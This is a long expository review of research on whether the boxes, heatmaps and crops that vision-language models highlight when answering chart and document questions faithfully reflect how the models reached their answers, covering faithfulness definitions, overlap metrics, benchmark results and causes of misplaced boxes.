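# Whether the regions a multimodal model highlights are faithful evidence of how it reads a figure

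## What would make a highlighted region faithful evidence?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, scans, documents and charts, and many of these systems can mark the part of the image that an answer is supposedly based on. The mark may be a rectangle around one bar of a chart, a coloured overlay on a chest X-ray, or an enlarged crop of a small label. The term *highlighted region* covers all of these, however they are produced.

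People want highlighted regions so they can check a model's answers. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a way of drawing them, gives the examples of a radiologist reading a generated report and an auditor checking a claim, who both need to know which part of the image the answer came from. A highlighted region helps with that only if it is related in the right way to the computation that produced the answer. That relation is hard to see from outside because a VLM computes with long lists of numbers that start out tied to regions of the image but gradually lose that connection.

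### How a VLM gets from a picture to an answer

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, describe how the most common design processes a chart. The software resizes the chart and cuts it into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and the encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented as a vector. An adaptor converts the patch vectors into the same format, and the resulting *visual tokens* join the tokens of the question in a single sequence.

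Each visual token can cover enough of an image that the model misses fine detail. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters), the adaptor compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In the newer Qwen3.8 encoder, which the AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) examined, one token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so an 800 by 800 diagram becomes about 625 tokens. In one photograph, the four white stripes on a shoe spanned just two tokens, and the model counted three stripes. When enlargement spread the same stripes over eight tokens, it counted four. A highlight on the shoe would have been in the right place both times, even though the first count was wrong.

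Tokens exchange information through *attention*. For each token, the model computes a weight for every token it can draw on. The weights add up to one, and the token's new vector is built from a mix of those tokens in those proportions. This happens in dozens of successive layers, with several parallel "heads" in each. The encoder uses attention too, so a visual token ends up holding information from outside its own square of pixels. *ResVision* compares the vectors for the same 32-pixel patch encoded inside a full image and inside a crop two tokens wide. Before any attention, the two vectors pointed in the same direction (a cosine similarity of 1.00), but after the full encoder their similarity was 0.39. The value a heatmap shows for a square therefore belongs to a token whose content depends heavily on the square's position and surroundings.

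The mixing continues inside the language model. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, describes localized visual information diffusing into the text tokens layer by layer.

Out of all this the model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything so far:

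p(tᵢ | image, question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The model generates its answer, and any accompanying explanation, by repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the sequence.

### Boxes, heatmaps and crops

Highlighted regions come in three kinds, and they enter this process at different points.

A *stated box* is a bounding box whose coordinates the model writes out as part of its response. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL to write these coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the image. Older object detectors have a dedicated component for producing boxes, but *An Architecture-Led Hybrid Report on Body Language Detection Project* (2025) points out that Qwen2.5-VL generates the coordinates as tokens. Because a stated box is generated as text, it cannot have influenced the answer if the model writes it afterward. If the box comes first, the answer is conditioned on it among many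 other things, and it may or may not have affected the answer.

A *heatmap* shows how important each part of an image is. Separate software computes it from the model's attention, its gradients or its response to edits to the image. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. Dong and Crisan multiply each attention weight by its gradient, so connections that also influence the output count for more. This produces a different map for each layer and each word of the question, and they warn that no single map always captures the whole process. Methods based on edits don't use the model's internals. *Occlusion* greys out one cell of the image at a time and records how the answer changes. *AnswerMap* instead shows the model one horizontal or vertical strip at a time and asks whether the thing in question is in it.

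These maps measure different quantities. *AnswerMap* classifies attention and gradient maps as records of routing (where information flowed), occlusion as a test of whether a cell was necessary, and the strip method as a test of whether a strip alone is enough. Two heatmaps for the same answer can therefore disagree without either containing an error. Attention and gradient maps require access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial systems, while *AnswerMap* needs only output probabilities and could draw maps for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol through the model's public interface.

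A *crop* is a part of the image that the model cuts out and enlarges while reasoning. As *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes, the model calls a zoom tool with a set of coordinates, and the tool returns the enlarged piece, whose tokens join the sequence before the model continues writing. Of the three kinds, only the crop gives the model new visual input, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

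### What reading a chart involves

In *Process and Representation in Graphical Displays*, a NASA study of how people read graphs, Gillan, Lewis and Rudisill list seven steps for adding two values from a line graph. The reader finds the name of variable A on the horizontal axis, finds A in the body of the graph, and reads its value off the vertical axis and holds it in memory. The reader then repeats these three steps for B and adds the two values. A chart with several data series needs another step at the start, matching the series name to a colour in the legend. So the general sequence is to find the series, find the mark (a bar, point or slice), read it against an axis or a printed label, and compute.

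People do not always look up the numbers in a bar chart. When asked which of two values is greater, they tend to compare heights instead. Gillan and colleagues found that a model in which everyone looks up numbers explained 61% of the variance in response times, while a model that allowed visual shortcuts for comparisons and for the total height of stacked bars explained 91%. Looking up the numbers and comparing heights involve the same bars, so a highlight covering two bars would look the same for either method. It would also look the same whether the question was about the bars' sum, difference or ratio.

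Something similar holds inside VLMs. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) studied two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on clean synthetic bar charts with made-up names. Both models read these charts correctly about 97% of the time. The study used activation patching, which runs the model on two charts that differ in one respect, copies the internal vectors at chosen positions from one run into the other, and measures how far the model's preference shifts back to the original answer. A score of 1 means it shifts back fully, and 0 means it doesn't shift.

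When one bar differed by a single axis tick, copying the vectors around the bar's top scored 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL, while copying the unchanged body of the bar scored 0.33 and 0.49. A box around the whole bar therefore mostly covers its less informative part. After legend entries were swapped, the vectors at the legend could restore the original answer in early layers but not in later ones. In the middle layers, the vectors at the question words that name the series could restore it instead. The vectors at the bar's position had little effect in any layer. A heatmap from a middle layer might well fail to highlight the legend even when the answer depends on it.

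Niu and colleagues also took the bar-height vectors from one chart and the axis-scale vectors from another, and put both into a run on a third. Both models shifted towards the value that the two imply together. The combining happens downstream, at a point with no location in the picture. (All of this concerns charts that both models read correctly. How a misreading goes wrong internally was outside the study.)

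A highlighted region can show at most where information came from. It can't show whether the model attached a printed value to a drawn element, even when it contains both the label and the line. *TerraArt* (2026) isolates this step with maps and charts in which moving only the printed labels reverses the answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases in which the model attends to the correct part of the image and then describes the wrong attribute. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) similarly reports that VLMs often pick out the right evidence but fail to use it. The starkest case is a counting test in *ResVision*, in which a strip contains more small shapes than it has tokens. A simple classifier recovered the exact count from the visual tokens every time, but the language model never did so from the same tokens.

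### Justifying an answer and explaining how it arose

Suppose a model answers 38 and draws a box around a bar. The box can support the claim that the figure justifies the answer, meaning that the bar stands at 38. Anyone can check this by looking at the chart. The box can also support the claim that the model got 38 *from* that bar. Looking at the chart cannot confirm this, because it is a claim about the model.

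*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "justification" from "introspection". "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" is a justification, whereas an introspective explanation would cite the high activation of some filter in the network. The researchers built a system that produces justifications because they thought these may be more useful to people who do not know how the network works.

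Research on text models makes the same distinction in different terms. A *corroborative* attribution points to a source that supports a statement, and a *contributive* attribution points to a source that caused it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) observes that the corroborative kind does not depend on the model, because the same source would still support the same output from another model. Similarly, a well-placed box around a bar would support an answer of 38 equally well if the answer came from a different model, a person or a random number generator.

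The distinction between evidence that supports an answer and evidence that led the model to it is most useful when the answer is wrong. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misreads a fact in its source text and writes something false. A search for supporting passages may find none, but a contributive method would return the passage that the model misread. On a chart, that would be a box around the wrong bar, which is a poor justification for the answer but is what someone looking for the error needs.

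A justification is enough for someone who only wants to know whether 38 is right, but someone deciding whether to use the model on the next thousand charts needs to know how it reached that answer.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and localization accuracy

The definitions in current use go back to Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion paper on text models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They insisted on separating two existing terms, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

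For figures, the *faithfulness* of a highlighted region is how well it reflects what produced the model's answer, and its *plausibility* is how right it looks to a person. Images add a third property, *localization accuracy*, which is how well the region matches the one that human annotators marked. Localization accuracy is closer to a careful measure of plausibility than to an objective measure of faithfulness.

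Each property can hold without the other two, and one invented chart can illustrate all three cases. The chart plots yearly sales of two products. Product B's bar for 2021 stands at 35, but according to a footnote in small print, auditors later restated the figure to 38. The question is what B sold in 2021, the correct answer is 38, and the annotators marked the footnote.

- **Faithful only.** The model takes the wrong year, reads B's bar for 2022 and answers 52. The highlight sits on the 2022 bar. The answer did come from there, but any reader would call the highlight misplaced, and it misses the footnote.
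- **Plausible only.** The model answers 38 because the company's annual report was in its training data. The highlight neatly frames the 2021 bar, which at a glance stands near enough to 38. The annotators marked something else, and the model used neither.
- **Accurately localized only.** The 38 again comes from training data, and the highlight falls on the footnote. It matches the annotators perfectly. A reader who has not noticed the small print sees a box below the axis, far from any bar, and takes it for a mistake.

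Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that an evaluation of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-provided labels. An explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and labels reflect people's ideas of what the model should have done. Scoring the three highlights against the annotators' footnote would give zero to the only faithful one.

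The rule changes how one reads some results. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026) tested open-source VLMs on photographs and questions from the VizWiz grounding dataset. The models tended to answer correctly while their explanations missed the correct region, which the study interprets as a sign that they lack visual grounding. That may be right, but the study compares the explanations with human-marked regions, so it measures localization accuracy. The models may also have used a part of the photograph that no annotator marked, or the method that drew the regions may have misrepresented what the models used.

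### Measuring overlap

Three ratios measure how well a highlighted region H matches an annotated region A. *Precision* is their shared area divided by the area of H, and falls when H includes area outside A. *Recall* is the shared area divided by the area of A, and falls when H misses part of A. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the shared area divided by the total area covered by H and A, and falls in both cases.

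If a chart is 100 by 100 pixels and the relevant bar is 10 pixels wide and 40 tall, the bar covers 400 pixels.

| Highlighted box | Shared area (pixels) | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bar's size, shifted 5 pixels sideways | 200 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| The bar's size, shifted 5 pixels upwards | 350 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 78% |
| The top 4 pixels of the bar, full width | 40 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
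| 80 by 80 pixels, around the whole plot | 400 | 6.25% | 100% | 6.25% |

The box shifted sideways shares 200 pixels with the bar, and the two together cover 600, which gives the 33%. The box has moved by only a twentieth of the chart's width, but bars are narrow, so the shift halves the precision, and the box may now include part of the neighbouring bar. The same shift would barely matter on a photograph of a dog. The box around the whole plot has perfect recall but gives the reader almost no information.

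The strip at the top of the bar scores 10%, far below the sideways box, yet Niu and colleagues found that the area around the top affects the value a model reads more than the body does. A highlight could therefore be close to what the model used and still get a low IoU.

Token size also limits a heatmap's precision. If a model received this small chart at its original size, with each token covering 32 by 32 pixels, the bar would touch at least two tokens. Highlighting only those two would cover 2,048 pixels, so precision would be about 20% at best.

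### Necessity and sufficiency

Testing whether a highlight is faithful requires comparing it with what the model does, whereas overlap compares it with what people marked. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the usual approach, which is to treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter and test that claim by erasing those parts. A region is *necessary* if removing or altering it changes the answer, and *sufficient* if the model can give the answer from that region alone. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) traces sufficiency testing to ERASER, a benchmark that required text models to make their predictions from extracted passages alone.

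Necessity and sufficiency are both hard to apply to charts. Erasure assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg spelled out but made a point of not endorsing. It fails in a bar chart. If a bar has no printed value, the bar is necessary but not sufficient, because reading its value also requires the axis. If the value is printed above the bar, the label is sufficient on its own, provided it is clear which bar it belongs to. But then neither the label nor the axis is necessary, because each can replace the other. *AnswerMap* makes the general point that redundancy hides necessity. If the answer stays the same after a region is deleted, the model may still have used that region when it was there. One alternative to deletion is a *counterfactual chart*, redrawn with some data changed so that the correct answer changes in a known way.

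Work on VLMs has adapted the 2020 definition in several ways. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) applied the text-erasure test to images. On V\* Bench, a test of fine visual detail, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5% when the experimenters masked the regions its model attended to, but only to 77.7% when they masked random ones. Liu and colleagues, who study crops, split faithfulness into *causal consistency* (the crops should make a difference to the answer) and *information sufficiency* (they should hold enough to derive the correct one). To measure sufficiency, they gave the crops to a separate model, GPT-4o, and compared its answer with the correct one. This measure relies on an outside reader and a human label, both of which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to exclude. A high sufficiency score supports the claim about justification, that the crops contain the evidence, but only causal consistency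 bears on what the model did.

*AnswerMap* stays closer to the original rule and uses no human-marked regions. One of its two tests is to delete the highlighted region and ask the model the question again. The other is to ask the model to point to the item in question and check whether the heatmap is high at that spot. Agreement is encouraging, but the heatmap and the point come from the same model, so they can agree and both miss what produced the answer.

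## How do models mark their evidence on charts, and how accurate are the marks?

Most benchmarks for highlighted regions would fail Jacovi and Goldberg's rule for testing faithfulness, because they score a mark by comparing it with a *reference box*, which shows where the benchmark's makers think the evidence is. The benchmarks differ in when the model produces the mark, who or what drew the reference boxes, and whether the model has to work out the answer itself, and each of these differences affects what a score means.

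### Asking for a mark

The most direct method is to ask the model for its answer and a box around the evidence in one response. *Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) names RefChartQA as an example of a dataset with boxes for single charts. Each of its 73,702 examples contains a chart, a question, the answer, and boxes around the chart elements that support the answer. Developers fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on these examples until it writes box coordinates along with its answers.

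The box can also be drawn after the answer. *ChartLens* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) calls this post-hoc attribution, which takes a chart and a finished answer and returns the chart elements that support the answer. The paper sets three criteria for the marked regions: each should bear directly on the answer (*relevance*), together they should cover all the visual evidence needed to justify it (*completeness*), and they should leave out irrelevant parts of the chart (*precision*).

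The ChartLens system first uses image-segmentation software to find the bars, pie slices and lines, and prints a label on each one. It then gives the labelled chart, the question and the answer to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o checks the answer against the chart and names the labels that support it, so it never has to write coordinates.

For answers that take several steps, *RADAR* (Rani, Garimella and colleagues, 2025) calls for a box for each step as well as for the answer. In one example, the answer is 5,478, the product of 66, the median of the blue bars, and 83, a value from the green bars. Boxes for the answer alone cover all the relevant bars but don't make the calculation clear, while boxes for the steps show which bars each part uses, and the text of each step names the operation. This partly solves the problem that a highlight over two bars looks the same for a sum,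 a difference and a ratio.

The RADAR method uses InternLM-XComposer2, an open-weight VLM with about 7 billion parameters. Given a chart, a question and the correct answer, the model writes reasoning steps. For each step, software slides windows of various sizes over the image and finds the one whose internal vectors are most similar to those of the step's text. The resulting box comes from the model's internals, but it only shows which part of the chart is most similar to the text.

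### Who decides where the evidence is

Software generated most of the boxes in RefChartQA. It first tries to match words in the question and answer to a single chart element. If that fails, it takes a short program that calculates the answer and boxes the values the program uses. The hardest cases go to GPT-4o mini, which receives the chart's data as text but not the image. The dataset accepts boxes from the program or GPT-4o mini only if the method that produced them reaches the known answer. A reference box therefore marks what one correct calculation needs, and other calculations may need different elements. Two people who reviewed a sample sometimes found several valid choices. For a question about the largest category in a stacked bar chart, one person might box the legend entry and another the whole bar.

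For about three quarters of their 1,244 questions, Suri and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the reference regions from the chart's data table, the question and the answer, and people then corrected the drafts. GPT-4o also chooses the labels in ChartLens, so any bias common to both steps that the checkers missed would raise ChartLens's score.

Rani and colleagues hired two annotators to draw boxes on 1,000 line and bar charts. The annotators' boxes for the answers overlapped with an average IoU of 0.52 on line charts and 0.58 on bar charts. When the annotators could see the reasoning steps, the averages rose to 0.56 and 0.65. A model could therefore agree with one annotator as closely as the other did and still get a score that looks mediocre.

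*DRAGON* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers charts, maps, infographics, circuit schematics and scientific diagrams. Models suggested regions, and six annotators selected and corrected them to find the smallest set that justifies the answer. Two people reviewed each item. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that different annotators may pick different, equally valid sets.

Two document benchmarks choose their reference regions by masking parts of the page and watching how a model responds. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, cut a page into elements such as paragraphs, tables and pictures, and cover them one at a time. They measure the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with *perplexity*, which is higher when the model finds the words of the answer less likely. Each element gets the score

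Δ = log(perplexity with the element masked) − log(perplexity of the full page)

This score is the average drop in log-probability per answer token when the element is removed. The highest-scoring element becomes the reference box if it scores at least 0.1 and is clearly ahead of the runner-up.

De Grandis and colleagues then tested the chosen elements on InternVL2.5-8B, a model that had no part in choosing them. Masking the chosen element made each answer token about half as likely on average, while masking a random region of the same size made it only about 16% less likely. Showing the chosen element alone did not reduce the likelihood of the answer. This is good evidence that the elements are necessary and sufficient to produce the reference answer, at least for these two models. The filtering also removed questions whose evidence appears in several places, and such questions are common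 on charts with printed values.

### How closely the marks match

RefChartQA reports results for several models fine-tuned on its data, including TinyChart, a 3-billion-parameter model built for charts. On machine-generated questions, most of which concern a single chart element, TinyChart answered 97% correctly and got every box right 84% of the time. On questions written by people, it answered 76% correctly but got every box right only 49% of the time.

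Training on boxes also raised TinyChart's accuracy on the human-written questions from 59% to 76%, although the accuracy of a similar model, ChartGemma, fell from 82% to 71%. TinyChart's improvement doesn't show that the boxes affect its answers, because the extra training may have made it better at reading charts generally. In that case, its answers would be just as good if it wrote no boxes.

Models without such training do much worse when they have to write coordinates. Suri and colleagues found that GPT-4o reached an F1 of only 8 out of 100 on real-world bar charts. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it counts whole bars instead of pixels. When GPT-4o could choose among printed labels, its F1 was 64. The prompts differed in other ways too, and a box counted only if its IoU with a bar was at least 0.9, which a slightly shifted box would miss. Still, much of the difference must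 come from GPT-4o's difficulty in writing four accurate coordinates for a bar it can identify. A model can therefore find the right bar and still state a misplaced box.

Rani and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose boxes for the answers had an IoU of about 0.02 to 0.03. The RADAR method reached 0.15 to 0.16, less than a third of the agreement between the two annotators. For the steps on bar charts, RADAR scored 0.08 when the model had written the steps and 0.20 when people had corrected them.

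Iyengar and colleagues tested newer models and gave them the correct answer along with each question. Kimi K2.5 did best on charts. Its best-placed box had an average IoU of 33% with a reference box, but the IoU between all its boxes and all the reference boxes was only 15%. On these two measures, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% and 11%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 16% and 10%. On maps, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54% and 28%. The models often found part of the evidence and missed the rest, or marked regions that the annotators hadn't.

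One question asked for the difference between two points on a line chart, 64 and 28, in 1985. All eight models correctly answered 36, but none marked both points precisely. They boxed titles, axis regions or entire lines instead.

The instructions may explain some of the low overlap between the models' boxes and the reference boxes. Two of the three prompts tell the model to include more regions when in doubt, while the annotators looked for the smallest sufficient set. But scores are also low with the third prompt, which doesn't have this instruction. The choice of prompt still affects where a model draws its boxes. On charts, the overlap between Claude Opus 4.6's boxes and the reference boxes was 5% when the model first listed the evidence in words and then boxed it, and 16% when it drew boxes and then revised them, with the same charts, questions and answers each time.

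Zhang and colleagues asked models only to locate elements, with queries such as "Where is the highest bar in the left bar chart?" They drew the reference boxes on 777 dashboards themselves. GPT-5's box had an IoU above 0.5 with the reference box for 4% of queries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did for 20%. When the models received just the relevant chart, these rates rose to 23% and 44%. A specialized system that first finds the chart and then the element, trained on the same kind of dashboard, reached 67% on full dashboards. The general models date from 2025 and have newer successors, but the specialized system's result shows that the task is feasible.

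### Right answers with the wrong region

The chart benchmarks above provide little evidence of how often a current model answers correctly but marks the wrong place, because they either supply the answer, don't ask for one, or use old models. The best recent data come from long documents. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 1,897 questions about PDF files that averaged 41 pages, and required a box around each piece of evidence. They also chose the reference regions by masking elements, counting an element as crucial if a strong model could no longer answer without it.

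| Model | Answer score | Answer and region both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The answer score is a quality rating converted to a 100-point scale, so the difference between the two columns isn't the exact share of wrongly cited answers. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus answer about equally well but differ greatly in how often they also point to the right place. The results mostly concern text, since only 7% of the crucial elements were images and 22% were tables.

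De Grandis and colleagues found a similar gap in open-weight models of up to 38 billion parameters. The best of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered 73% of questions about presentation slides correctly, but got both the answer and the box right for only 22%. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on the benchmark's own training examples raised its share with both right to 44%.

*VisProve* (2026) trains a model to cite evidence in scientific documents. In one example, the model correctly answered a question about a ranking shown in a chart, but put its box over the text next to the chart. A reader would at least notice that the box is not on the chart. According to the paper, its reference boxes may not be the only valid evidence, so a mismatch with them is not always an error.

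### The case for highlights

A highlight can be useful even if it isn't faithful. Suppose a model says the highest monthly sales figure on a dashboard is 38 and draws a box around a bar. The dashboards that Zhang and colleagues collected contain about eight charts and other components each, so the box saves the reader some effort in finding the right bar. The reader can then check that the bar's value is 38 and that no other bar is higher. If so, the answer is right, even if the model guessed it or remembered it from training.

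ChartLens can mark the evidence for an answer from any source, including a commercial model whose internals are secret, so checking an answer this way doesn't require access to the model or trust in it. Organizations that need to approve a figure in a report can use it without ever running experiments on the model.

A box in the wrong place can still help readers spot an error that a number alone would not reveal. Some of TinyChart's wrong answers on RefChartQA came with boxes that matched the answer but not the question, so a reader who checked the box could see that the model had answered a different question.

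Both benefits have limits. A correct box shows where the numbers are, but the reader still has to check what the model did with them. In another RefChartQA example, TinyChart boxed the right elements for a question about the sum of the two smallest expenses but answered 1,093.8 instead of 1,143.8.

Before treating a misplaced box as a warning that an answer may be wrong, a reader needs to know how often that model misplaces boxes when its answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually cites the right region when it answers correctly, so a misplaced box is a good reason to check its answer. Qwen3.6-Plus cites the wrong region for most of its correct answers, so a reader who investigated every misplaced box would mostly find correct answers.

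### Accurate marks and faithful reasoning

All of this supports using highlights as justification. Several of the benchmark papers make the bigger claim that their benchmarks measure how faithfully a model reasons, but their experiments don't support it.

Iyengar and colleagues gave the models the correct answer and had them find only the evidence for it, so the boxes can't reflect how a model reasons towards an answer. This means the benchmark is not a "direct evaluation of reasoning faithfulness", as they describe it. In one prompt, the models were told to mark the regions "that a human would reasonably inspect", and a model that did this perfectly would be predicting human behaviour. Because the models never answered the questions, the experiments also can't show that models often answer correctly without identifying the supporting regions, which is one of the study's conclusions.

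Rani and colleagues want to reveal which parts of a chart "informed" a model's conclusions. Their method also starts from a known answer, and the model writes the steps to fit it. In the version with the best scores, human annotators corrected some of the steps, and a box for a corrected step can't show how the model reasoned. Another of their tests comes closer to testing sufficiency. They blacked out everything outside a box containing the correct answer and asked the model the question again. They scored the new answers by how similar their wording was to the correct ones, and the results were about 0.87 on one measure and 0.51 on another. Neither score measures how often the model read the right value.

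Ma and colleagues have a better basis for their claims, because their models answer the questions themselves. They use the term "attribution hallucination" for a correct answer that cites the wrong region, and describe the model as grounding its answer in the wrong passage. But they measured only which region the model cited. A model that read the right table and then wrote the wrong coordinates would get the same score as one that never used the table. The first case is a realistic possibility, since GPT-4o did much better when it could choose labels. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model used the wrong region.

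A high score would not show that the marks are faithful either. ChartLens, for instance, receives only the chart, the question and the finished answer, so its marks can't reflect how another model reached that answer.

A single model also appears able to mark evidence without answering the question. De Grandis and colleagues asked models to locate the evidence for a question and write nothing else. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average box F1 of 44, compared with about 40 when it also had to write the answer. When the researchers supplied the correct answer, the F1 rose only slightly, to 47. A model with this ability could add a well-placed box to an answer it got some other way.

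The masking procedure behind DocAttriBench measures how a region affects Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the dataset's answer rather than the model's own. When another model's box matches the reference box, the match shows only that the other model pointed to something Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed. Testing faithfulness would require masking regions for the same model that drew the box and checking whether its own answer changes. Models such as ChartPoint, which are trained to mark regions as they reason, need this test as much as any other.

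### Correct answers with incorrect explanations

Models also explain their answers in words, and even a correct answer can come with an explanation that the chart doesn't support. *Beyond Answer Correctness* (Dahiya and Saini, ICML 2026) tested a vision-language model on 200 questions from ChartQA-Pro, a chart benchmark. The model answered nearly all of them correctly, but 87.1% of its correct answers came with explanations containing unsupported claims. Training in two stages, first on the subject matter and then on keeping to the evidence, reduced that share to 35.7%.

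The study calls this share the "faithfulness gap", but it counts a response as faithful if the visual evidence supports its claims, so the gap measures justification. The training made the explanations more accurate, but the study doesn't test whether they also reflect the model's actual computation more closely.

*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen et al., 2026) examines explanations of scientific figures with several panels, where a reader has to connect a sample in one panel with its measurements in another. Lu and colleagues collected answers and short explanations from 15 models on 251 questions, and used GPT-6 Astra to compare each explanation with reference facts that people had reviewed. The share of correct answers whose explanations contained a clear factual error about the evidence ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 57% for Molmo2-8B, a small open-weight model. These rates are lower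 than the 87.1% partly because Lu and colleagues counted only statements that contradict the figure. The models and figures also differed.

They also separated errors in choosing what to describe from errors in reading it. Qwen3.5-35B, for instance, answered a question about mice by describing the human group in the figure, and read that group's data correctly. A box around the data it described would expose that mistake. Reading errors were more common in every model, and a box helps less with those. InternVL3.5-38B identified the right protein state in one figure but said its share had changed by about −10 percentage points, when the figure shows −6. A box around the right data would have looked correct with either number.

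## Why might a box the model states differ from what the model used?

A model has to write the box's coordinates as text, and GPT-4o's results showed that a model can identify the right bar and still get the coordinates wrong. A misplaced box therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model misread the figure. A model can also state a well-placed box but reach its answer some other way.

### Writing a box one token at a time

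In an example from *Readout ≠ Recovery* (Juanico, 2026), a prompt tells Qwen3-VL-4B to find a spoon in a photograph. The response contains a field called bbox_2d, followed by the numbers 357, 216, 708 and 549. The first two numbers locate one corner of the box, and the last two locate the opposite corner.

*ConFoThinking* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) argues that this format is fragile because positions in an image are continuous but the model must write them as discrete symbols. Suppose the left edge of a box should be at 357 on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the model writes numbers digit by digit. If it writes 358, the edge moves by a thousandth of the image's width, which nobody would notice. If it writes 457, the edge moves by a tenth, which on many charts is enough to reach the next bar. Each mistake is a single wrong token, and standard next-token training doesn't account for how far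 that token moves the box.

*Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why models often answer questions about documents correctly but rarely mark where the answer is. Older vision models learned directly from box positions, whereas VLMs learn to predict text. *Hi-Token* (2026) describes a typical result. When the target is one zebra in a group, models find the right area but draw boxes that include neighbouring animals or cut off part of the target. The paper proposes new tokens that each specify an axis, a decimal place and a digit to fix this.

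Locating an object also relies on partly different model components from recognizing it. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studied LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B on photographs. They used activation patching to measure how much each attention head contributed to recognizing an object or writing its box, copying one head's output at a time from a run on the original photograph into a run on a version with the object removed. The ten most important heads for each task had only two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL.

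The tasks aren't independent, though. Switching off the heads that mattered for recognition also made the boxes much worse, so the models seem to identify an object first and locate it second. A model could therefore identify an object correctly but put the box in the wrong place. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the visual tokens covering an object with uninformative ones, InternVL's score for boxes fell from 73% to 11%, while the share of objects it named fell from 83% to 33%. Some information about the objects had probably spread to other tokens, where it could support an answer but not an accurate box.

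The coordinates take shape in the model's late layers. Juanico ranked the 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-VL-4B's internal vector by how much they contribute to the coordinate tokens, then disturbed the top half in one layer at a time. This did no harm up to layer 24 of 36, but at layer 34 the share of objects with an adequate box fell from 59% to 41%. The ranking came from the model's final output stage, so earlier layers may represent positions in other parts of the vector. Even so, an error could arise between locating an object and stating its coordinates.

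### Attention in the middle and late layers

Wu and colleagues looked for such a discrepancy in Qwen3-VL-8B, using photographs from V\* Bench and a zoom tool that the model controls by writing coordinates. They selected cases in which the final answer was wrong and the stated box had an IoU below 0.1 with the true region. For each layer they then calculated how strongly the text tokens attended to each of the two regions:

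score of a region = average attention per visual token in the region / average attention per visual token in the whole image

An attention score of 2 means a region receives twice as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly. In the middle layers, where the model combines text and image, the true region scored higher than the stated box. In the late layers, which produce the coordinates, attention could shift so that the stated box scored higher. Pixel Reasoner, another model that zooms by writing coordinates, showed the same pattern.

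Wu and colleagues conclude that the model had already found the right place and that the drift led it to write the wrong box. But the causation could also run the other way, because a model that has settled on the wrong box may attend to that box while writing its coordinates. They observed attention in this analysis without intervening on it, so they can't tell which explanation is right. All the selected cases also ended in wrong answers, so none of them shows a model reading the figure correctly while stating the wrong box.

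In their proposed system, the model does not write coordinates. They trained it to concentrate its attention in one layer on the relevant region, and trained a separate detector to turn the resulting heatmap into a box. With this system, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 92.1% of the V\* questions correctly, compared with 86.4% when it wrote coordinates for the zoom tool. This result fits their explanation, but the system also learned from thousands of examples with marked regions, which may account for some of the improvement.

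### Reading a box from the model before it writes one

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, found a related discrepancy without relying on attention. They gave six open-weight models (about 3 to 8 billion parameters) descriptions of objects in photographs and had them write boxes. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the box from the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any coordinates. They fitted the formula to the model's own boxes, so the fit used no information about which boxes were correct.

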